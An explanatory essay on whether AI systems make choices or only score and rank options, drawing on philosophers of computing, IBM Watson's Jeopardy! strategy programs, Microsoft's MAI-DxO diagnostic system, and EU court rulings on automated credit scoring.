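# Do AI systems choose? Ranking, deciding and the choice that judgement requires

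## What choosing is, and why judgement is said to need it

Philosophers of computing have long asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems make choices or only carry out calculations that people then treat as choices. The question matters most for judgement, which means settling what is true, or what to do, where no fixed rule determines the answer. Doctors, judges and managers do this when they diagnose, sentence or hire. Since the 1970s, several writers have argued that judgement requires choosing among competing options and that computers do not choose, however good their results. On this view, a machine only scores and ranks the options.

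That description leaves a lot open. Suppose a patient comes to a clinic with chest pain and shortness of breath. A program considers three diagnoses and gives a strained muscle a probability of 0.6, pneumonia 0.3 and a blood clot in the lung 0.1. Each diagnosis is an option, meaning something the system could assert or do, in a form it can evaluate. Assigning the probabilities is scoring, and ordering the diagnoses from most to least probable is ranking. The ranking alone doesn't determine what should happen to the patient next. With the same ranking, the program could announce the top diagnosis, announce all three, order a scan or stay silent.

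Selection is any step that returns one option out of several. The usual rule returns the option with the highest score, which here is the strained muscle. A program could instead pick at random, weighted by the probabilities, and return the clot about one time in ten. Or it could assert an option only if its score exceeds a threshold; with a threshold of 0.7, it would assert none of the three. A selection becomes a decision when it settles what the system, or the person relying on it, asserts or does. If the program displays "strained muscle" and the doctor overrules it, the program has selected and the doctor has decided. Acting is a further step, since the doctor may decide on a scan and then find that the scanner is out of order.

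The ranking also depends on which score is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that an untreated strain does 1 unit of harm, untreated pneumonia 20 and an untreated clot 100. Multiplying each harm by the probability of that diagnosis gives the expected harm of ignoring it.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Harm if untreated | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained muscle | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pneumonia | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
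| Clot in the lung | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

A doctor who scans for the clot first reverses the program's order without disputing its probabilities, because the doctor is deciding what to do, whereas the program estimated what is probably wrong. McCall (2020), in *Decision*, makes the same distinction between practical and cognitive decisions, and writes only about the practical kind. It is less clear that cognitive decisions involve choice, because philosophers disagree about whether anyone chooses what to believe, and some AI researchers have proposed a machine that weighs hypotheses without choosing among them. Comparing the three numbers is also a late step in a longer process. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, which grew out of work on software for clinicians, covers the whole process, starting when someone notices that there is a decision to make.

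As a starting definition, a choice is a decision among options based on the chooser's own evaluation of them. The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit similarly considers choosing as choosing for a reason, which presupposes that the chooser prefers some options to others. A doctor who tosses a coin between pneumonia and a blood clot, and treats whichever comes up, has selected and decided but by this definition has not chosen. The dispute about machines is about whether a choice needs anything beyond this definition.

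### The claim and the people who make it

The argument that machines do not judge has two premises. The first is that judgement requires choosing among competing options. The second is that machines score and rank options but do not choose among them. Hardly anyone states the argument this baldly, and the writers who come closest hold rather different views.

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences back into questions. Users confided in it so readily that he became alarmed, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about what people should not hand over to computers. He wrote there that instrumental reason can make decisions, but "there is all the difference between deciding and ...". *The Limits of Computation* (Berry,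 2023) quotes this line along with Weizenbaum's remark that power is nothing without the power to choose. A short summary of the book by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as a computational activity that somebody can program, and choice as the product of judgement, which can take in emotions and can compare apples with oranges without first turning each into a number.

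In that summary, choice depends on judgement, whereas in the argument above, judgement depends on choice. If choice comes only from judgement, showing that a machine chooses would also show that it judges, but if choice is just one ingredient of judgement, most of what judgement requires would still have to be shown.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and took it to say that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed to his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued that a computer gets its knowledge of the world through a different upbringing from a human being's, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs, and that there are tasks people ought not to give it. He even grants in the book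 that computers can make "judicial decisions" and "psychiatric judgments", and that these are sometimes correct, though always made on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". This does not easily support a flat claim that machines cannot judge. Weizenbaum seems to have used the word "judgment" loosely for a computer's outputs but strictly when discussing the grounds for them.

What the strict sense amounts to is less clear. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, a sympathetic review, complained that Weizenbaum had concentrated on the defects of calculation and left the reader wondering what concept of judgement could take its place. Angus also made more of the apples and oranges than the slogan usually gets. Anyone can add them after relabelling them "pieces of fruit". What no formal procedure can show is that "pieces of fruit" is the right heading for the purpose. The same goes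 for the table above, which put muscle pain and a possible death on one scale, at 1 and 100. The multiplication is beyond reproach. The scale came from outside it, and a critic could reasonably say that whoever fixed those figures did most of the judging. (Some options may resist any common scale, which is a difficulty for human choosers too.)

Other writers reverse Weizenbaum's use of "decide" and "choose". In *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, Bergstra (2012) says that software agents "choose without deciding". For Bergstra, an agent makes a decision only when it acts in a definite role, with explicit intentions and an expectation of how the decision will serve them, and produces a tangible piece of information for others to carry out. Signing the contract for a used car is a decision in this sense, but braking when the traffic light turns red is not, even though the driver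 has picked one of several possible actions. By this standard animals never decide, and programs normally don't either, although Bergstra allows that engineers could build one that did. The earlier *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011) treats choosing as more primitive than deciding, and counts a computation that returns one of several options, with no intended effects, as merely a choice.

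So Weizenbaum would say that the diagnosis program decides but does not choose, and Bergstra would say the reverse. They may not disagree about the program at all, because each uses one word for the mechanical step and the other for something weightier, but they assign the words in opposite ways. From here on, this report departs from both and uses "decision" for any selection that settles what someone or something asserts or does, and "choice" for a decision that rests on the chooser's own evaluation, so not every decision is a choice.

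Andrew Likierman, a professor of management practice and former dean of London Business School, comes closest to the two-premise argument. In London Business School's *Good news for humans*, he defines judgement as combining relevant knowledge and experience with personal qualities to make decisions and form opinions. He writes that people exercise it through their awareness, their knowledge of whom and what to trust, their understanding of their own feelings and beliefs, "the way we make our choice" and, where there is a decision, their ability to deliver what they have chosen. Choice is one of several elements in this account. Likierman concludes that a machine does not exercise judgement, whatever it does, and that even a future system that matched everything a human can do would not exercise it.

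Likierman's grounds are a list of seven things that machines lack: consciousness and intentionality (the capacity of a mind to be about something), abstract thought, a grasp of context and irony, conscience, empathy, the ability to anticipate the unexpected, and the ability to fill in what is missing from incomplete information. The list doesn't include an inability to choose, so his second premise has to follow from the other items. Some of these are abilities that anyone can test, and the claims about abstract thought and irony have become less plausible as language models have improved. But no test score would settle whether a machine has consciousness, conscience or feeling. Likierman says his conclusion holds even for a machine that equals human performance, so it has to rest on these three, and he doesn't explain why settling a diagnosis on the evidence would need them.

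In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts judgement with "reckoning", a word he takes from Thomas Hobbes, who held that reason is nothing but reckoning. Reckoning is the manipulation of representations that a system receives as input. Smith counts as reckoning both the early AI programs, which drew long chains of logical inferences from a few clear-cut statements, and the neural networks that replaced them, which draw shallow inferences from enormous numbers of weak correlations. The University of Toronto reports the book's definition of judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action.

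Smith writes in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* that reckoning lacks commitment to the world. A system with judgment must direct itself at the world and not merely at its inputs, tell appearance from reality and defer to reality, and have something at stake, so that it cares whether it is right. Smith says he would not believe it if a cup of coffee seemed to leap two inches into the air. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had knocked the desk, that there was an earthquake, or that the cup had not held coffee. If none of these explained it, he might begin to doubt the categories in which he was describing the scene. Impossible things do not happen, so a person with judgment treats an apparent impossibility as evidence of a mistake and looks for the mistake.

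In the clinic, this demand concerns the list of diagnoses more than the selection from it. The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 1, which leaves no room for a fourth illness or for the possibility that the laboratory mixed up two patients' blood samples. A doctor with judgement in Smith's sense would keep both in mind. A program could reserve some probability for "none of these", and many do something similar, but Smith would call that one more entry in a scheme that somebody fixed beforehand, and he holds that no finite scheme captures everything relevant. His argument hardly concerns choosing itself, so he could concede that the program chooses, in the minimal sense, and still deny that it judges. In the abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith said that nothing in AI as then conceived approached what judgement requires. Because his complaint is about a system's stance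 towards the world and not its skill, better results do not answer it directly. Still, if a system reliably caught swapped blood samples, it would be much harder to say what was missing.

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that this conception is highly idealized. It may be a fair standard for intelligence, but it is less useful than Smith supposes for deciding when and how to use AI. Smith himself admits that people constantly fall short of it, and we can infer little from humans' capacity for judgment about how often they exercise it or what happens when they don't. In deciding whether to deploy AI, Pamuk would rather ask how likely the human and the machine each are to make mistakes, and how bad those mistakes would be. Pamuk also suspects that people narrow their definitions of intelligence as machines advance. In the eighteenth century, feats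 of mental arithmetic were considered a sign of genius, but they lost that status once calculation became mechanical.

This seems right as a point about policy, but it also somewhat weakens the case for using Smith's standard as a test for choice. A tired doctor who settles on pneumonia because it fits well enough, without much caring and without questioning the list, has judged poorly, but it would be odd to say the doctor made no choice. Smith's requirements seem better suited to separating good judgement from bad than to separating things that choose from things that don't, unless there is an argument that a being which never meets them differs in kind from one that sometimes does. Smith probably thinks there is such an argument, and Pamuk's objection doesn't rule it out.

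### Five questions about choice

The disagreements so far run together several things that one could ask about the diagnosis program, or about the doctor:

1. Does the system represent several options?
2. Does it evaluate them?
3. Does that evaluation settle the outcome?
4. Could it have taken another option, and in what sense?
5. Does it stand behind the result?

The answers can come apart. A coin toss between two diagnoses could have gone the other way, yet the coin evaluates nothing.

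Smith presses the first question hardest, because he thinks a system must have a list of options and also be able to recognize when that list is inadequate. Angus's point about fruit is relevant here too. A much weaker requirement is that the alternatives be present in the system in some form before it settles on one. A thermometer that shows 39 degrees doesn't meet even this requirement, because 38 was never present in it as an alternative to reject.

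The second and third questions matter most to McCall and Ullmann-Margalit. McCall holds that deliberating, in the sense of comparing possible actions and then settling on one, is what sets human beings apart, or at least humans and the higher animals. Weighing alone would not be enough, because an evaluation need not determine the outcome. A program might compute the expected harms and then return whichever diagnosis comes first in the alphabet. A doctor might make up his mind as the patient walks in and consult the figures only to write the report. On the second question, Weizenbaum objects to the grounds on which a computer evaluates, without denying that it does evaluate. Likierman's demand for feelings, beliefs and a sense of whom to trust is also basically about grounds.

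Weizenbaum also raises the fourth question. In a passage that Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, applies to computers, Weizenbaum won't use the word "judgment" for a logical process "which could have only one outcome". In a lecture slide at the University of Southampton, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad lists a version of this popular objection, that computers can't choose because they only do what their programs tell them. He replies that it isn't clear whether people can really choose either.

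Whether a system could have taken another option depends on what "could" means. In the strictest sense, it could have done so only if it was possible for the outcome to differ with everything about the system and its surroundings exactly the same. A program that always returns the highest-scoring option fails this test. Whether people pass it is the old problem of free will, and Harnad's reply relies on that problem. In a looser sense, a system could have done otherwise if it would have done so had its evaluation come out differently. The diagnosis program passes this test, because it would return pneumonia if the 0.6 and the 0.3 were swapped. Adding a random draw would bring the program nearer to the strict sense, but this seems the wrong kind of freedom, since it weakens the link between evaluation and outcome that the third question is about. Weizenbaum remarked that computers can "flip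 coins in much more sophisticated ways" than any patient human being, and he meant this as a reason to keep them out of courtrooms.

The fifth question is about commitment, which means standing behind an option as one's own so as to be answerable for it. Smith insists on the first part, the caring, while others insist on answerability. In 1972 Weizenbaum worried that no human being was responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which left nobody to argue with and no basis for a challenge. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a 2026 article on medical ethics, argues that medical decisions require a genuine capacity for moral choice, and that AI lacks the consciousness and sense of responsibility that go with it, so a clinician cannot pass accountability on to AI. On this view, a comparison of error rates like Pamuk's would not settle who should decide, because a program that was right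 more often than the doctor still could not answer for its mistakes.

Caring and answerability are different requirements, and a system might meet one without the other. Bergstra's account shows how much answerability depends on things outside the system. On this account, a decision carries weight because the decider holds a role that others recognize, and Bergstra found it hard to imagine an artificial agent with that sort of authority unless it was impersonating a human who had it. But people confer these roles, so a hospital could give the diagnosis program one, or take it away, by changing its rules about whose word starts a treatment, without changing the program's code.

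## Watson and MAI-DxO: ranking answers, then deciding whether to give one

In February 2011 Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, won a televised two-game match of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the strongest players in the show's history. IBM's engineers had written one program to rank possible answers and others to decide what to do next, so Watson is a good example of what a decision adds to a ranked list.

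Under the show's rules, it can make sense not to answer. After the host finishes reading a "clue" (the show's term for a question), the first player to press a buzzer may try to answer it. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and reopens the clue to the other players. Not buzzing has no direct effect on a player's score.

### From a clue to a ranked list

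About two dozen IBM researchers spent four years building DeepQA, the program that produced Watson's answers. If a clue asked for a certain university in New Jersey, DeepQA first analysed the wording to work out what sort of thing the answer had to be. It then searched a large store of text for anything that might fit, often finding hundreds of candidates. The search was deliberately broad, because a right answer missed at this stage could not be recovered later.

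Next, DeepQA looked for evidence on each candidate by retrieving passages that mentioned it together with words from the clue. Dozens of small scoring programs graded the match on different points, such as whether the candidate was the right type of thing, whether the dates agreed and how closely the passage's grammar resembled the clue's. A last stage merged duplicates, such as "Princeton" and "Princeton University", and combined each candidate's scores into one confidence, using weights learned from old clues with known answers. DeepQA then ranked the candidates by confidence. For the New Jersey clue, the ranking might be Princeton 0.6, Rutgers 0.35 and Seton Hall 0.05 (invented figures).

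Deciding whether to give an answer requires calibrated confidences, meaning that about six in ten of all the answers with a confidence of 0.6 are right. A badly calibrated program could still rank answers well, since halving every confidence leaves the order unchanged, but its confidences would be a poor guide to when to withhold an answer.

### The threshold for answering

Say that a right answer gains g, a wrong one loses l, and silence counts as zero. If p is the probability that the top answer is right, then answering brings in, on average,

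p × g − (1 − p) × l

Answering beats silence when this is above zero, which means when p × g is greater than l − p × l. Adding p × l to both sides gives p × (g + l) > l, and therefore

p > l / (g + l)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 1/2 when the stakes are equal and 3/4 when the loss is three times the gain. Princeton, at 0.6, lies between the two, so the same ranking leads to the answer "Princeton" with equal stakes and to no answer with the larger loss. If a right answer gains $1,000, answering gains an average of $200 in the first case and loses an average of $600 in the second.

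Now suppose an opponent buzzes first and wrongly answers "Princeton". Rutgers had 0.35 of the remaining 0.4 and Seton Hall had the rest, so the probability of Rutgers rises to 0.35/0.4, or 0.875, which is above even the stricter threshold. A player who kept quiet at 0.6 now has good reason to buzz and give the second answer on the list.

DeepQA's ranking orders universities and does not include the option of staying silent. Something always comes top of such a list, however weak the evidence, and a better ranking would not change that. To abstain, a system needs to compare answering with not answering, and it needs some estimate of what each is worth. A player that raises its threshold for answering gets a larger share of its answers right but gives fewer of them, and in *Jeopardy!* its opponents can then answer the clues it passes over.

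### What Watson's strategy programs added

The player with the most money at the end of *Jeopardy!* wins, so dollars are only a means to winning. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes the programs that made Watson's decisions based on its chance of winning. They decided whether to buzz, which square of the board to open next, and how much to wager in each of two special situations.

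The team built a simulator of the whole game to estimate how a decision would change the chance of winning. The simulator left out language, and its players got clues right or wrong at random. The team took the rates from records of thousands of old episodes and made separate models for average contestants, champions and the ten best players. They then tuned Watson's strategies over millions of simulated games. When they checked the simulator against 55 real practice games with very strong former champions, it predicted the results better than they had expected from something so crude.

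The state of the game can greatly change the threshold for buzzing. Suppose one clue, worth $1,000, is left before the final round. The leader has $20,000, the second player has $9,800, and only the second player is going to buzz. The second player will lose unless they get this clue right, because players can at most double their money in the final round and the leader can bet nothing. A wrong answer is therefore no worse than not buzzing. In the formula, l is 0, so the threshold is 0 and the player should buzz with any answer. Tesauro and colleagues call this a "desperation buzz".

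With $10,200, the same player should probably keep quiet. A wrong answer would drop the score below half of the leader's and lose the game, while a right one would help only a little. If, say, the player wins 25% of the time after silence, 27% after a right answer and never after a wrong one, then g is 0.02, l is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.93. The $400 difference raises the threshold from 0 to 0.93, although the clue and the ranked answers are the same.

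Wagers are even further removed from the ranking. In the final round, each player writes down a secret bet before seeing the clue, so there are no candidate answers yet to rank. Suppose the leader has $15,000 and the second player $10,500. The leader's standard bet is $6,001, enough to stay ahead even if the second player doubles up. If the second player bets no more than $1,500, they will finish with at least $9,000 even if they answer wrongly, which beats the leader's $8,999 if the leader is also wrong. A leader who expects this can bet $3,000 or less and be safe against it, but then the second player could overtake them with a large bet. The best wager depends on what the opponents are likely to do, so Watson calculated its bets using statistical models of how people bet.

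Watson made its best-known mistake in the final round, when it answered "Toronto" in the category U.S. cities. Players must answer in that round, so no threshold could have stopped Watson from answering. It had bet only $947 and stayed well ahead.

Tesauro and colleagues report that the programs raised the chance of winning compared with both simple rules of thumb and the way human contestants had played in past episodes. Watson found the squares that allow special wagers faster than people do, and it calculated bets and thresholds more precisely than anyone could during a live game. The team also drew lessons for human players, who they say should generally bet more on those squares. The calculated thresholds were surprisingly low for buzzing first and surprisingly high for answering after someone else's mistake. Presumably this is because a player who stays silent at the start leaves the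 clue to two opponents, whereas after a mistake at most one opponent is left to take it.

A critic could reply that the strategy programs also only rank. The buzzing program estimates the chance of winning with each of its two options, buzz and don't buzz, and puts the option with the higher chance first. That is correct, so ranking and deciding needn't involve different kinds of calculation. They differ in what follows from the result. DeepQA could put Princeton first and Watson might still say nothing, but once the buzzing program had put "buzz" first, Watson buzzed. A critic who says that machines only score and rank therefore has to explain what is missing at this second step, and pointing out that it involves scores isn't enough. This argument probably wouldn't have troubled Weizenbaum, who denied only that computers choose.

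### MAI-DxO and the decision to stop asking

Watson had a few seconds per clue and no way to ask for more evidence. A doctor with an uncertain diagnosis can ask another question or order a test, and so has to decide when to stop. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is a system for doing this with a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how one model plays five doctors in turn:

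- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, ordered by probability, and revises it after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests per round that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the current favourite and looks for evidence that contradicts it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests where they would serve as well, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
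- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After this debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or, if its certainty exceeds a threshold, commits to a diagnosis, which it cannot take back.

The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model holds the complete case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file has no result for a test, this model makes up a plausible one, because the researchers had noticed that the reply "not available" revealed which lines of inquiry were on the wrong track. A third model scores the final diagnosis against the true one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Each visit is priced at $300, and each test at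 what a large American health system charges for it.

Microsoft's team published a newer version of the study in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases, against 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, it scored 80% against the physicians' 47%. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the costs and the results for GPT-5, the underlying OpenAI model, working alone. The table shows the results from both versions of the study on the difficult cases.

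| Version | Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Physicians, no references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2025 | o3 (an OpenAI model) alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO, standard | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2026 | Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
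| 2026 | MAI-DxO, standard | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The 21 physicians in the 2025 version worked under harder conditions than in everyday practice. They were generalists who worked alone, could not look anything up, and were given cases that the journal had selected for being hard. In reality they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that work-ups cost less when the system designs them than when doctors do, but in the newer version that holds only for the configuration with a budget. Simulated cases also do not show whether patients would do better, which is partly why Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

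Comparing MAI-DxO with the same model without the panel is more informative about choice. The panel adds only about four percentage points of accuracy to GPT-5, but it cuts the cost of diagnosis by a third. The model already had most of the medical knowledge, and the panel mainly changes how the model acts when it is uncertain. In one case that Nori and colleagues describe, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. In the first round, the panel considered that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked. The patient admitted drinking the sanitizer, and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

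### What a test is worth

Nori and colleagues remark that o3 on its own seemed to lack "a theory of information value". Decision theorists define the value of a piece of information as how much better the outcome will be, on average, if one decides after getting it instead of now. A test is worth doing when this value exceeds its cost.

The earlier patient with chest pain had a 0.1 probability of a blood clot, and an untreated clot would do 100 units of harm. Leaving aside the treatment of pneumonia, if blood thinners prevent all of this harm, treating a real clot gains 100 units. If they do 20 units of harm to a patient who has no clot, then by the formula the doctor should treat when the probability of a clot exceeds 20/120, or about 0.17. This patient's probability is only 0.1, so the doctor should not treat.

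The doctor could also order a blood test that comes out positive in 90% of patients with a clot and 20% of patients without one. Out of 100 patients like this one, 10 have a clot, and 9 of those test positive. Of the other 90, 18 also test positive. The probability of a clot after a positive result is therefore 9 in 27, or 0.33, so the doctor should treat. After a negative result it is 1 in 73, so the doctor should not treat.

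| Course of action | Expected harm per patient |
|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 18 |
| Treat no one | 10 |
| Test, and treat if positive | 4.6 |

The 4.6 comes from the 18 patients in 100 who get blood thinners needlessly and the one whose clot the test misses. The best the doctor could do without the test was 10, so the test is worth 5.4 units. The doctor should order it if its cost and risk total less than that.

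A positive result reverses the decision, even though a strained muscle is still the most likely diagnosis, at 0.44. Another test might either raise the probability of a clot to 0.15 or lower it to 0.05. The doctor would learn something from it, but both figures are below 0.17, so the doctor would do the same thing either way and the test would have no value for the decision.

So a test that reduces uncertainty is not always worth having. MAI-DxO looks for tests that separate the leading diagnoses, and its developers fault o3 for not seeking the greatest reduction in uncertainty per dollar. Reduction in uncertainty is a reasonable substitute for a test's real value in their benchmark, because naming the disease is all that counts there. But two diseases may call for the same treatment, so using this measure in a clinic could lead to tests that change nothing for the patient.

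The benchmark also treats abstaining differently from the clinic. MAI-DxO can put off a diagnosis but must eventually give one, and a wrong diagnosis scores no worse than none. This makes l 0 in the formula, so any guess is better than giving no diagnosis. The system's threshold only determines when it stops looking for more evidence. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the benchmark couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

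### Whether the designers did the choosing

Many people will probably say that the engineers did the choosing in both systems. They fixed what counts as winning, what a test costs and when to stop, and the machine computed the rest.

IBM's team plainly set Watson's ends, and once changed them. In practice games, Watson maximized its probability of winning. For the televised match, where second place was also worth something, Tesauro and colleagues had it maximize the probability of coming first plus half the probability of coming second. Suppose a bold wager gives a 50% chance of first place and 10% of second, and a cautious one 45% and 40%. The bold wager scores higher under the old measure, by 0.50 to 0.45, but the cautious wager scores higher under the new one, by 0.65 to 0.55. Watson's ranking of the two bets followed from a formula that its designers wrote, including the value it gave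 to second place.

It doesn't follow that the designers chose the bets. They had no particular bet in mind, and some of the results surprised them, though surprise alone proves little, since people can be surprised by the answer to a long sum they set up themselves. A better test is what would have to change for the decision to come out differently. If Watson had buzzed whenever its confidence passed a constant 0.5, its designers would have settled in advance that the state of the game made no difference to when it buzzed. But Watson calculated its threshold from the game in progress, so a few hundred dollars on an opponent's score could change the threshold without an engineer being involved. Designers can therefore settle more or less of a decision in advance.

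The objection would also count against people. The show's producers fixed the stakes for Jennings and Rutter too, but the two players still chose when to buzz. A hospital may instruct its doctors to treat every patient whose risk of a clot exceeds some figure. One might say that a doctor who follows the instruction has chosen less than a colleague who weighs the harms afresh, but the colleague did not decide that death is bad either. People can, however, question the objectives they are given. Jennings could have decided that he would rather entertain the audience than win, and a doctor can think the hospital's figure is wrong and ignore it. Watson had no way to question its objective. If choosing requires that ability, Watson did not choose, but for a reason unrelated to ranking.

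With MAI-DxO it is harder to say what the designers fixed. They wrote the five roles and the stopping rule, and they built the versions with and without a budget. But the benchmark reports accuracy and cost separately and sets no rate of exchange between them. In the 2026 figures, going from the budget version to the standard one buys 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred patients for $3,189 more per patient, or about $139,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is a good price is a question for whoever picks the version, and this may be a hospital manager who has never met the designers. (Where one company produces a score and another acts on it, the same division of labour becomes a legal problem.)

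The objection is even harder to sustain for the models that worked alone. The researchers told them only to ask enough to reach a diagnosis and to give it when ready, without supplying a number for "ready". Whatever determined when they stopped came from their training, so an objector would have to stretch the word "chose" a good deal to say that the people who trained a general-purpose language model thereby chose when to stop testing a particular patient.

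These systems also weren't given a fixed list of diagnoses, the kind of scheme Smith objects to. One patient in the newer version of the study kept falling, bruised easily and had bleeding gums and loose teeth. According to 凤凰网, GPT-5 working alone pursued nerve disorders and ended with a vague combination of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums with an old stomach operation and a diet almost without fruit, considered scurvy, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed it. The designers had built the system to look for what the leading diagnosis fails to explain, but the system added scurvy to the list itself. This meets part of what Smith asks for, but not all of it, because the model that held the case files was there to report findings faithfully, so MAI-DxO never had to suspect that a laboratory had mixed up the samples.

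## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a private credit agency in Germany, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their loans. It assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did. If 85 out of 100 comparable people repaid their loans, the score might be 0.85. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which factors went into the score or how much each counted. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

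The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether computing the score was already a decision under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU answered that it is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

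### Article 22 and the Court's reasons

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court reads this right as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can generally ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Another article of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

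If only the lender decides, these rules don't apply to the agency. To apply them, the Court had to establish that the score itself was a decision, that it was based solely on automated processing, and that it affected OQ seriously enough.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. It dealt with automation in a few lines, since the question from Wiesbaden was explicitly about a score that a computer had produced. Had the Court examined the lender's refusal instead, the lender could have replied that an employee had looked at the file, so the decision was not solely automated. To establish the effect on OQ, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding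 that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU also considered what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She could demand one from the lender, but lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. Dividing the work between two companies could therefore leave her with no one both able and obliged to explain the outcome.

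This argument is about what people need protection from, so it would be a poor guide to what the word "decide" ordinarily means. If harbour masters nearly always closed their ports when the weather service predicted a storm, few people would say that the forecaster decided to close them. The Court was open about its method, though. EU judges interpret a provision by its context and purpose as well as its wording, and the purpose here was to protect people against particular risks of automated profiling.

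The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, and did not itself find that SCHUFA had broken the law. The only possible authorisation was a paragraph of the federal data protection act which, as the Wiesbaden judges had pointed out, regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. The judges also seriously doubted that this paragraph was compatible with EU law. Without it, SCHUFA would have been violating the prohibition.

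### What the agency has to explain

Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the judgment did not determine how much information a person can demand. That question reached the Court after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good.

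The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that a person in CK's position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this duty, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation is meant to enable her to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

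An explanation such as "with no missed payments last year, your score would have been 0.95 instead of 0.85" shows that the result depended on the evaluation. But the customer may still not know why she was refused, because that also depends on what the phone operator does with a 0.95. In CK's case, the score was good, so a clear account of it would have made the refusal more puzzling.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

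In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its version of Article 22 was no longer phrased as a right and instead listed the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". This addressed a dispute over the word "necessary", since one might argue that automation was not necessary for a loan contract if a bank employee could have assessed the application.

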